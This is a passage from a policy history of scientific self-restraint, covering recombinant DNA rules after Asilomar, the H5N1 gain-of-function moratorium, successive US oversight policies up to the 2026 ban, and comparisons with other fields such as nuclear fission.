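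Cook-Deegan's count leaves out a case at the University of California, San Diego. In August 1980, Samuel Ian Kennedy, a researcher there, acknowledged that he had accidentally cloned the wrong virus, in violation of the guidelines. The Michigan Daily's *Scientist responsible for faulty cloning suspended* (1980) reports that the suspension lasted one day and ended when the laboratory was secure, after somebody had stolen a bottle of rabies vaccine virus from it, though the headline suggests that the university punished him for the cloning. Kennedy also described six to eight anonymous calls to his home demanding that he stop his work.

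Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), violated the rules deliberately. He wanted to treat inherited blood disorders by putting working genes into patients' blood cells, and in May 1979 he applied to the university board that protects human research subjects. The biosafety committee also had grounds to review the plan because it involved recombinant DNA. To avoid that review, Cline and his colleagues offered to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. According to Cook-Deegan, this change arguably made the treatment more dangerous for the patients and less likely to help them.

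Four outside experts judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, before UCLA's board had decided, Cline treated one patient in Israel and another in Italy. He used recombinant DNA, though he had told both patients he would not. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished. Rumours spread among blood specialists. When an NIH ethicist telephoned to ask about them, Cline denied doing the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October.

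He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to certain new applications. Both patients lived for more than a decade with the help of other treatments. Cook-Deegan regards the breach of the rules on human subjects as the far more serious offence. He thinks the punishment fitted it because it mainly damaged the man's reputation, which was apparently what he had acted to promote. The case also shows how widely a funder's rules can apply, since the guidelines covered any experiment, even one done abroad, that used molecules made with federal money.

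### Companies

Cook-Deegan says privately funded researchers were not bound by the guidelines but followed them voluntarily, at first because they feared the hazard and later because they understood that a breach could make the public lose trust in the whole field. Johnson, an industry scientist, recalled that his organisation had halted its work until after Asilomar. According to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010), NIH set up a formal voluntary compliance programme in January 1980 for laboratories it did not fund.

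This evidence about companies is weaker than the evidence about universities. A company outside NIH funding had no grant to lose, and outsiders could not obtain its files through the kind of request that exposed the missing paperwork at Harvard, so a company with no recorded violations may simply not have been checked. Universities and companies were also less separate in practice than under the rules. Goodman approached Eli Lilly and Genentech in March 1977, within two weeks of hearing from an NIH official that the plasmid was uncertified. The trial judge concluded that commercial interests had driven the group's continued use of the results, which Rutter had denied before the Senate.

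### Cambridge and Congress

The first serious challenge to scientists' control came from the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The city held public hearings on recombinant DNA in June and July 1976, just as NIH was releasing its guidelines. The council imposed a moratorium on the research until it and the citizens were satisfied that it was safe, and appointed a citizens' review board to investigate. In February 1977 the council let the research go ahead under an ordinance that added city guidelines and created a city biohazards committee to oversee them.

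Many molecular biologists feared that the public would stifle their research, but this did not happen in Cambridge. Citizens there reached much the same conclusion as the scientists at Asilomar, though they also insisted on local oversight by people outside the laboratories. By 1981, five cities and two states had adopted their own rules.

Almost everyone expected Congress to go further and pass a law. On 7 March 1977 the National Academy of Sciences held a public meeting on recombinant DNA research in Washington. Protesters sang "We shall not be cloned", and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, came to complain that nobody had invited him. Members of Congress had already introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years, but Congress never passed a law.

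Cook-Deegan gives several reasons. NIH's advisory committee had started work and had added some non-scientists, researchers had shown that bacteria exchange genes in nature, and the first copied genes had made the benefits easier to see. Scientists also lobbied hard. In July 1977 *Science* published a resolution against restrictive legislation, signed by 173 participants in the Gordon Conference, where the public debate had begun four years earlier.

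The public did not yet know about the UCSF violation. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of it in the spring might have led Congress to pass a stricter and less flexible law, though he allows that a prompt, open report might have reassured people instead. If he is right, self-governance survived the months when it was most at risk partly because scientists had failed to report on themselves. The bills probably also helped the guidelines by giving Fredrickson, the NIH director, a clear example of the shadow of hierarchy to point to. He could tell researchers who disliked his committee to consider what Congress might impose instead.

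### How the rules loosened

Evidence on the risk began to arrive in 1977. In June, specialists at an invitation-only workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that *E. coli* K-12 carrying recombinant DNA could not start an epidemic. NIH also planned experiments with polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, to measure the hazard directly. A resident of Frederick, Maryland, sued to stop the experiments until NIH had completed a full study of their environmental impact. The suit delayed them until the autumn of 1978, when a court allowed them to go ahead.

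In December 1978, NIH relaxed some containment rules. It also enlarged the advisory committee to 25 members and gave a third of the seats to non-scientists, so the public gained a larger say when fewer decisions remained. From January 1980, researchers could do most experiments at P1, the lowest level of physical containment. In September 1981, the committee recommended turning the guidelines into a voluntary code of practice.

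Johnson attributes the loosening of the rules partly to practical experience and partly to people who knew about infectious disease and containment. He notes that most of the scientists at Asilomar were molecular biologists. Inviting a wider range of people in 1975 might have led to milder rules on infection, although critics usually suppose it would have made the rules tougher.

### Who framed the question

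The main criticism of Asilomar is that molecular biologists chose both the question and the people who would answer it. They asked how to prevent laboratory accidents, and so left out weapons, ecology, ethics and most of the public. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, said in 1974 that the planned conference was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", which he was sure would constrain researchers too much. GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) quotes the remark as evidence that the conference was meant to keep control in scientists' hands.

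In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) argues that Asilomar's legacy is this approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule. When scientists govern themselves, he writes, the public may acquiesce and science may keep its autonomy for a while, but the arrangement eventually breeds distrust. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) draw on the history of biotechnology to criticise the Future of Life Institute's Asilomar AI principles.

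Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that self-regulation succeeded for four decades because scientists took part in it. They write that researchers around the world were willing to pause exciting experiments and were unusually open to other disciplines, the press and the public.

The compliance record mostly supports Baskin and colleagues, but "self-regulation" overstates how far scientists governed themselves, because NIH could enforce the rules by withdrawing grants and Congress threatened for some years to do more. Scientists contributed rules that other scientists thought reasonable and that NIH could revise as evidence came in. Cook-Deegan believes that more burdensome or less flexible rules would have led to more violations.

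Scientists did not always press for weaker rules. In the summer of 1975, NIH's committee circulated a draft of the guidelines, and 49 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a letter complaining that the draft weakened the safeguards agreed at Asilomar. The committee adopted a stricter version in December. This counts against the view that scientists simply wrote lenient rules for themselves, although two years later many were campaigning just as firmly against a law to regulate the research.

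The critics are on firmer ground about what the conference left out:

- **Weapons.** Participants in 1975 regarded the problem as largely solved, because governments had recently signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Later revelations showed that some states had defied it.
- **Ecology.** Containment offers no guidance for organisms that people release on purpose. Farmers now use engineered bacteria to supply nitrogen to crops on millions of acres of American land.
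- **Ethics.** In June 1980, a month before Cline's experiments, the heads of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Jimmy Carter that no government body was properly addressing the fundamental ethical questions of genetic engineering. NIH's committee set up a working group on human gene therapy only in 1984. That group's successor drew up more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer before treating patients.

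Hurlbut's claim about distrust is harder to check. Fredrickson also describes about five years of recrimination after Asilomar, but he thinks the scientists put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves in public. By his account, people may have become suspicious because scientists had warned them rather than shut them out. Cambridge is some evidence for Hurlbut's claim, since a bitter dispute there ended with the research going ahead once citizens had investigated it themselves.

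Lessons from this history are hard to draw because the feared hazard may never have been large. Cook-Deegan writes that the supposed dangers have not proved substantial. If so, there would have been no epidemic even without a moratorium or guidelines, and the absence of one does not show that the rules protected anybody. Similarly, the known laboratory violations did no harm, but that is little evidence of how much harm a violation would do in a field where the danger is real. The record is better evidence of how scientists behave. Competitive scientists mostly put up with delay and expense because of an uncertain danger, under restrictions that eased within a few years. Cook-Deegan doubts that they would have done so indefinitely with large prizes waiting.

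### The anniversary summit of 2025

From 23 to 26 February 2025, more than 300 people met at Asilomar for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University and one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of research, or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. This account comes from *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* (Cernea Clark, 2025), an article in Rice's own magazine that is favourable to the event.

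The organisers tried to answer the old complaints about the guest list by inviting regulators, social scientists, entrepreneurs, artists and journalists as well as biologists, and by giving 60 younger participants a prominent role. The agenda covered biological weapons and the release of engineered organisms, both missing in 1975, along with AI, synthetic cells and the future of biotechnology. The summit coincided with deep cuts to federal research funding in the United States. NIH had used such funding to enforce its original guidelines.

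Over the next three months, the participants drafted and revised separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than trying to agree on a single statement. Of these, 27 won enough endorsements for publication. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) summarises several, including one that condemns biological weapons. The appeal on AI and biotechnology proposes building safeguards into new applications, keeping confidential records of orders for synthetic biological molecules, and designing screening that can detect harmful molecules even when an AI tool has invented them.

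The same appeal suggests "data access levels" for AI models, patterned on the biosafety levels for laboratories, with tighter access for riskier models. The appeal concedes that such levels would not be enough alone and would need additions such as watermarks and checks on users' credentials. Evo 2, a genome model that one group discussed at the summit, shows why. Its developers had left the DNA of viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the result online.

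Before the summit ended, 49 organisations and 41 individuals issued an open statement rejecting it as "a closed-door event of screened participants geared towards those who stand to gain". They wanted governments to regulate biotechnology on the precautionary principle, through bodies with real authority and independent funding. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified food and signed the statement, adds that several scientists critical of biotechnology applied to attend but were not admitted. Many of the signatories are long-standing opponents of the technology, and their list of its harms is partisan. Still, the complaint about admission has some force, because the organisers choose who attends even when they invite a wider range of people.

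The summit also had less immediate effect than its predecessor, whose statement NIH had adopted within a day. Only a tenth of the participants had to endorse an appeal for it to pass, and the appeals that passed went into an archive at Rice's library.

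## Why did the virologists' moratorium not settle the gain-of-function dispute?

Influenza researchers declared a moratorium of their own in January 2012, after two laboratories made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. The pause lasted a year, and no signatory is known to have broken it. Yet the dispute grew after the pause ended, and since 2014 the US government has increasingly set the rules. The dispute began over two manuscripts, at a time when life scientists relied largely on journals to catch dangerous results.

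### How journals screened manuscripts

In January 2003, little more than a year after someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and newsrooms, a group of journal editors and scientists met in Washington to discuss what they should not publish. *Science*, *Nature* and other journals published the group's *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* the next month. The group accepted that some results were too useful to terrorists to publish, though nobody could yet list them. If an editor concluded that a paper's likely harm outweighed its benefit to society, the authors should change it or the journal should reject it. Each journal would decide how to check papers for this risk.

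A committee of the US National Research Council under Gerald Fink, a geneticist, then attempted the list. Its *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually called the Fink report, named seven classes of experiment that deserved review before they began. They were experiments that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a germ resistant to useful drugs;
- make a germ more virulent, or a harmless one harmful;
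- make a germ spread more easily;
- change the range of species it infects;
- help it escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

The committee wanted the local biosafety committees that already oversaw recombinant DNA work to review these experiments, and it left decisions about publication to scientists and journals. It also proposed a national advisory board. In 2004 the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could advise on papers and policies but not block them.

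The journals' screening caught very little. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the field's journals, began screening early. Of the 13,929 manuscripts submitted to it from the beginning of 2002, 313 dealt with germs or toxins on the government's control list and received a special check. Two went on to the society's publications board. Most other journals had no procedure. In a survey of biomedical journal editors that David Resnik and two colleagues published in 2011, about 8% of the 155 respondents had a written policy on dual-use research, and about 6% said they had reviewed any such work in the previous five years.

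These figures could mean that dangerous manuscripts are rare or that editors fail to recognise them. Finding out which would require rereading the manuscripts that passed, and neither count included that.

When editors did notice a problem, they were willing to consult the government but kept the decision to publish, as two cases from 2005 show. US health officials asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a mathematical model of a terrorist attack on the milk supply. The journal's editors delayed the paper for some weeks, listened to the officials, and published it. That autumn, *Science* was about to print a paper on the reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic when the government asked the new advisory board for an urgent opinion. The board voted for publication, but Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, wrote that he would have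 published the paper even if it had voted against.

### Two manuscripts on bird flu

H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of the confirmed human cases up to 2011 were fatal, so it was important to know whether the virus could ever spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison both investigated this with NIH funding. Each found that an altered virus could pass between mammals. Fouchier described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, while his manuscript was with *Science* and Kawaoka's was with *Nature*.

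The advisory board reviewed both manuscripts that autumn. In December the government announced that the board had unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had never recommended this before. Its members wanted the details to go privately to people who needed them, such as public health officials who monitor outbreaks.

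Thirty-nine influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day moratorium in *Science* and *Nature* on 20 January 2012. They would stop experiments likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, but other research on the virus could continue.

In February WHO held a small meeting in Geneva, attended mostly by influenza specialists. They concluded that nobody had a workable way to share the details with only some people. They favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay and extending the moratorium in the meantime. The researchers then extended it indefinitely.

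The advisory board met again on 29 and 30 March, after Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their manuscripts and explained that the viruses were less dangerous than early reports had suggested. The board now supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of its members, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour that result. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had made him obtain an export licence to send it abroad.

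Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has campaigned against such experiments for years, argues in *Biosomething* that the board overlooked catastrophic risk. He draws on an ethics article from one of ASM's journals, which found that the board had concentrated on scientific benefits and left laboratory escape to existing safety rules. His conclusion goes too far, because the board's members had written in early 2012 that an H5N1 pandemic would be an unimaginable catastrophe. But the ethics article does point to a gap, because the board was considering whether to publish the research after the viruses had already been made.

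### What the pause was meant to achieve

The 2012 signatories said that their research was important and that they were doing it safely, and that governments and institutions needed time to decide how to handle it. When 40 researchers ended the moratorium in January 2013, they said it had met its purposes, which were to explain the benefits to public health, describe the safety measures, and let governments review their policies. Researchers could resume wherever their own authorities had settled the conditions. Those in the United States, or abroad with American funding, had to wait for US officials to finish doing so. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that new American rules on certain pathogens, including H5N1, came out the following month.

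Unlike Paul Berg's group in 1974, the influenza researchers had already made up their minds about the danger. Their pause gave them time to persuade others, but it could end even if they persuaded no one outside the field. They never wrote a code for the research, so the government had no code from them to adopt when it intervened.

The virologists also had no technical way around the disagreement. Weakened bacteria had made agreement possible at Asilomar, where the bacteria only carried the DNA under study. In the influenza experiments, researchers were studying the virus's ability to spread, so they could not remove it for safety. They could work with weakened strains or study single viral proteins instead, but the two sides disagreed about how much these partial substitutes could reveal.

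The moratorium was also narrow. In August 2013 Fouchier, Kawaoka and about twenty colleagues announced plans for similar experiments on H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun to infect people in China that spring. The moratorium would not have covered this work even if it had still been in force.

### The rival groups of 2014

In the summer of 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, old vials of smallpox turned up in a storeroom on the NIH campus, and the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of mild influenza virus with H5N1. In July a group of scientists met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as the Cambridge Working Group and called for a halt to experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there had been an objective, quantitative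 assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. Hundreds of others later signed the group's statement.

One of its founders, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, tried to put a number on the risk with Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert. They started from records of American high-containment laboratories, in which workers had caught infections at a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They then took estimates from earlier modelling that one infection with an easily transmissible influenza virus would have a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives

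0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 and 0.002 × 0.6 ≈ 0.001,

or a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of starting a pandemic, for each year that one laboratory did the work. In their worst case, a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion people. A 1-in-1,000 chance of that is an expected toll of 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. They argued that no foreseeable benefit justified such a gamble when safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

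A second group, Scientists for Science, formed within weeks. Its members, who included Fouchier and Kawaoka, held that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely and that the research was essential to medicine. Their best argument was that viruses undergo the same changes in nature as in the laboratory, but without any containment. If bird flu can adapt to mammals, it may do so on a farm, and people who know what to look for could start on a vaccine sooner. They also argued that nobody can list the benefits of basic research in advance, so a risk-benefit calculation will always undercount them.

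Fouchier also objected that Lipsitch and Inglesby had calculated the risk using infection rates from laboratories that handled other germs with fewer precautions. His own staff were vaccinated, worked behind extra barriers, and had antiviral drugs and quarantine available in case of an accident. After adjusting for each safeguard, he estimated about one accident in 33 billion years.

The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, and both have an obvious weakness. The figure of 0.2% rests on four infections, none of which happened in a laboratory like Fouchier's. Fouchier's figure is low because he multiplied many small probabilities, which is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. A tired or badly trained worker can defeat several at once, and the accidents of 2014 happened at institutions with good reputations. Lipsitch's range seems more believable, but a few more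 years of accident records would hardly have settled the matter. The groups also disagreed about who may accept such a risk on behalf of people who gain nothing from a paper in *Science*. Both groups said they would welcome a meeting, but the government had already acted by the time the National Academies held one in December 2014.

### From funding pause to executive order

On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding from any source to pause voluntarily. The order halted 21 projects at first, and NIH later exempted 10 of them. During the three-year pause, the advisory board deliberated and a contractor produced a risk assessment of more than a thousand pages.

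In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced the pause with a review framework. If NIH staff thought a proposal was likely to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, they were to refer it to a department panel before funding it. By 2021 the panel had reviewed three projects. The number was small partly because the definition covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and exempted surveillance and vaccine development. Referral also depended on officials at the agency that wanted to fund the work. Because the panel met in private, outsiders could not judge whether it was seeing the right proposals.

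COVID-19 showed that this definition was too narrow. As Zimmer and Mueller (2022) explained in The New York Times, the disease has a low fatality rate but spread so widely that it devastated the world. In a 2022 draft, the advisory board proposed that officials also review work on pathogens that kill a small share of the people they infect. The board had begun its latest reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to deal with the pandemic (Zimmer and Mueller, 2023).

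An experiment at Boston University caused alarm in 2022 and exposed another gap. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports that university officials said the federal rules did not cover the study because federal money had not paid for it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, opposed the board's direction altogether. In *Let the Experts Shape U.S. Biotech Regulations*, she argued that conspiracy theories about the coronavirus were driving the opposition to gain-of-function research, and that the proposed rules would hamper the prevention and treatment of infectious disease.

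In May 2024 the White House issued a new policy that was narrower than the 2023 proposal, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but covered many more experiments than before. Its two categories were dual-use research of concern and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. For the first, NIH listed all the agents on the government's control list, all germs in the highest risk group and most in the second-highest. Lipsitch, a critic for more than a decade, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer than the old guidance, but he regretted that the public would not learn the details of the risky work.

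The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gave 6 May 2025 as the effective date, so institutions had a year to prepare. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which paused federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy within 120 days (summarised in the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*). Some researchers welcomed the order. Others told *Science* that its wording was broad enough to stop low-risk studies with large benefits, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

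In June, NIH began to terminate or suspend projects under its *Implementation Update* (2025). The notice defined dangerous gain-of-function research as research that makes a disease-causing agent more transmissible or better able to cause disease. University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) repeated this definition for the university's staff. The effects reached well beyond influenza. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat.

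The 120 days ran out at the beginning of September 2025. The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months later, and officials published it on 28 July.

### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier ones from 2012, 2014 and 2017. Under the older policies, officials mostly began with a list of germs. They are now to begin with what an experiment might produce. Research is dangerous gain-of-function research, and ineligible for federal money, if it meets two conditions. First, it aims at one of seven outcomes, achieves one, or has a substantial risk of doing so:

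1. making an agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules);
2. defeating immunity or a vaccine;
3. making an agent resist useful treatments or evade detection;
4. making it more stable or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
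7. recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

Second, it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions or lost trade in an important farm commodity.

Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these outcomes were in the Fink report. A direct comparison shows that the first five of the seven were, and the last two are new. Scientists drew up the original list to decide which experiments needed discussion, and the government has adapted it into a list of experiments it refuses to fund.

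Whether research is prohibited depends almost entirely on the second condition, because the first is very broad. The policy's definition of a biological agent includes any microorganism that can harm any living thing. A bacteriophage would seem to qualify, so widening the range of bacteria it attacks for use as a treatment would meet the fifth outcome. That work would be prohibited unless someone judged its societal consequences to be small. The policy's guidance on that judgment is inconsistent. The introduction describes research that nobody should do "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm.

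A second class, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. Agencies may fund it once a review establishes that it is not in the prohibited class. Work meets the threshold if experts would expect the outcome with more than trivial likelihood.

Separate rules apply to research abroad. Agencies may not fund work in a "country of concern", or work outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Elsewhere abroad, they must check that oversight is adequate before funding research that could reasonably pose a threat. The policy does not list the countries of concern, though 虎嗅网 takes China to be one.

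### How a project passes through review

Suppose a university biologist wants to study how the tuberculosis bacterium becomes resistant to a drug. Before she applies for a federal grant, she must decide whether the project is prohibited, potentially dangerous or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. A designated university official must also certify that the application is accurate.

A researcher who thinks her project may be dangerous takes it to her university's review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. She and the committee write an initial analysis of the risks and benefits. If the agency is considering the grant, they add a full assessment and a plan that includes any changes to the experiments needed to keep the work out of the prohibited class.

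The agency sends this to a single federal panel, which the policy calls the independent third-party review body. The panel should give its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or a case critical to national security. It is not independent of the government, since the funding agencies set it up and officials sit on it alongside outside experts. But it is independent of the agency that wants to fund the project. This corrects one weakness of the 2017 framework, under which the department that funded most of the research also reviewed it.

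Once the work begins, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If the biologist finds that it may fall into the prohibited class, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

Most applicants will attest that their work falls into neither class, so it matters a great deal that they answer honestly and competently. The federal panel may audit up to 25% of these negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the panel could examine very few. The government awards so many biology grants that a single panel would struggle to come near the 25% limit.

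An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. These penalties can apply to failing to recognise and report a dangerous result as well as to lying about one. Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* warns of possible liability under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money obtained through false statements. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. A technician who knew of a false attestation would therefore have a financial reason to report it, which nobody had in San Francisco in 1977.

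Like the recombinant DNA guidelines, the policy does not bind a company that takes no federal money. The government "strongly encourages" such institutions to adopt similar procedures, and hints that not doing so may make it harder to get federal funds later. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take new legislation. But universities with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind each year, which narrows the gap that the Boston University case exposed.

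The policy also covers journals, whose editors "could consider" giving manuscripts on potentially dangerous work stricter review than usual. Screening by journals is still voluntary twenty-three years after the editors' statement.

### When the rules take effect

Section 4 of the policy sets several deadlines that run from its issuance, rather than a single starting date, and the document is dated 20 July. Published accounts differ on the timing. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November as the expected implementation date, and Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) gives it as the date the whole policy takes effect. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, counts the deadlines from the public release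 on 28 July, which would make each of them eight days later.

| Step required by section 4 | Time allowed | Deadline, counted from 20 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies set up the federal review panel | 90 days | 18 October 2026 |
| Agencies issue guidance to research institutions | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
| Officials publish the list of foreign entities of concern | 120 days | 17 November 2026 |
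| Institutions set up review committees and name a responsible official | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |
| Agencies put the new conditions into grants and contracts | 180 days | 16 January 2027 |

The deadline for guidance is mid-November, and institutions have two more months to set up the systems they need. The policy's first section adds to the confusion by giving agencies 180 days to issue guidance, but NIH has adopted the shorter period. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, promises guidance within 120 days and keeps flagged projects paused until both the guidance and the review panel exist.

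At the beginning of October 2026, none of these deadlines had passed. In early September, NIH's web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still showed no detailed requirements of its own. A separate NIH draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), released on 19 August, proposes to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines with a biosafety policy for all biohazards. The public can comment until 19 October.

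### Research done only on a computer

Under the 2026 policy, the ordinary rules apply if a researcher uses software to design an altered virus and proposes to make it, but not if the work is purely computational. Such work, including building models and designing new biological agents, is prohibited only if it involves an entity of concern. The same modelling project could therefore be acceptable at an American university but ineligible for funding if a listed foreign institute took part.

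The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to follow developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* contrasts this with the ban on funding for dangerous laboratory work. AI was deliberately left out of that ban. Zimmer and Mueller reported in 2022 that the advisory board was already discussing software that might identify how to make a pathogen spread faster, and the 2024 policy had encouraged institutions to oversee such software voluntarily.

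There is a case for excluding computational designs from the funding rule. A digital design cannot infect anyone, and a broad ban could cover the protein models that researchers use to develop vaccines. But a funding rule works best before the work is done, and once a design file is published, people who have never applied for a federal grant can obtain it. For now, restraint over biological AI models in the United States depends mostly on the people who build them.

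### Support and objections among scientists

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit federal prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. He also asks scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it falls into a high-risk class. Wain-Hobson is enthusiastic about the policy. He approves of putting responsibility on the lead investigator, who knows the work best, and of having a separate class for uncertain cases, since no list can cover everything biologists will try.

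Wain-Hobson bases his argument for a ban on a distinction between viruses that already threaten people and viruses that exist only because somebody made them. He writes that neglecting the first kind would be a dereliction of duty, but that the second adds a new danger. In August 2026 W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the Baltimore Sun that gain-of-function research is essential to detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could cause pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one case in which the dangerous kind helped to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

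It is a fair challenge, and defenders of the research should answer it with cases. But it assumes that people can tell the two kinds apart beforehand, and many of the objections concern that assumption. ASM says the policy defines its categories so broadly that shutting down the research they cover would impede the response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should spend money on safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research. Gronvall believes the policy is meant to "put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Her claim about motive is hard to test, but a chilling effect is plausible whatever the motive, because investigators may drop borderline projects rather than risk losing five years of funding by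 misjudging one.

Lipsitch's doubts carry particular weight because he has wanted stricter controls since the bird flu experiments. He told the same reporters that the possible ways of carrying out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". A lenient agency could decide that almost nothing has serious societal consequences, while a strict one could stop half of tuberculosis research. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper published in September, urges the agencies to adopt defined, transparent criteria so that different reviewers would judge the same experiment the same way.

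## What happened when other fields restrained themselves?

Physicists tried to keep dangerous results to themselves 35 years before Asilomar. Since then, some cryptographers have let an intelligence agency read their papers before publication, geneticists have asked one another not to start pregnancies with edited embryos, and synthetic biologists have renounced efforts to create an organism that nobody yet knows how to build.

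| | Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Cryptography, 1980s | Embryo editing, since 2015 | Mirror life, since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed restraint | Mostly refugee physicists in New York | A study group of academics and one agency lawyer | Geneticists, some of whom had developed the editing tool | Biologists, some of whom were working towards it |
| What researchers were to give up | Open publication | Publishing without a prior government reading | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Building a mirror organism |
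| Who could enforce it | Journal editors | Almost nobody | Governments and hospitals | Funders and suppliers |
| Who refused or defected | The leading French group | Authors who did not submit, and one activist | One Chinese researcher and his team | Nobody so far as is publicly known |
| How it ended | Failure, then near-total secrecy a year later | The scheme faded after about a decade | The norm survives, under commercial pressure | Still open; the US bans federal funding |

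### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began worrying about nuclear weapons before anybody knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that if a neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two particles, and each of those did the same to another nucleus, the chain reaction would release enormous energy. Two years later he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. He predicted that action would seem premature to many people until it was too late. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' letters and on interviews, reports that leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also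 suspected him of wanting money because he had taken out a patent, although he had persuaded the British government to keep it secret.

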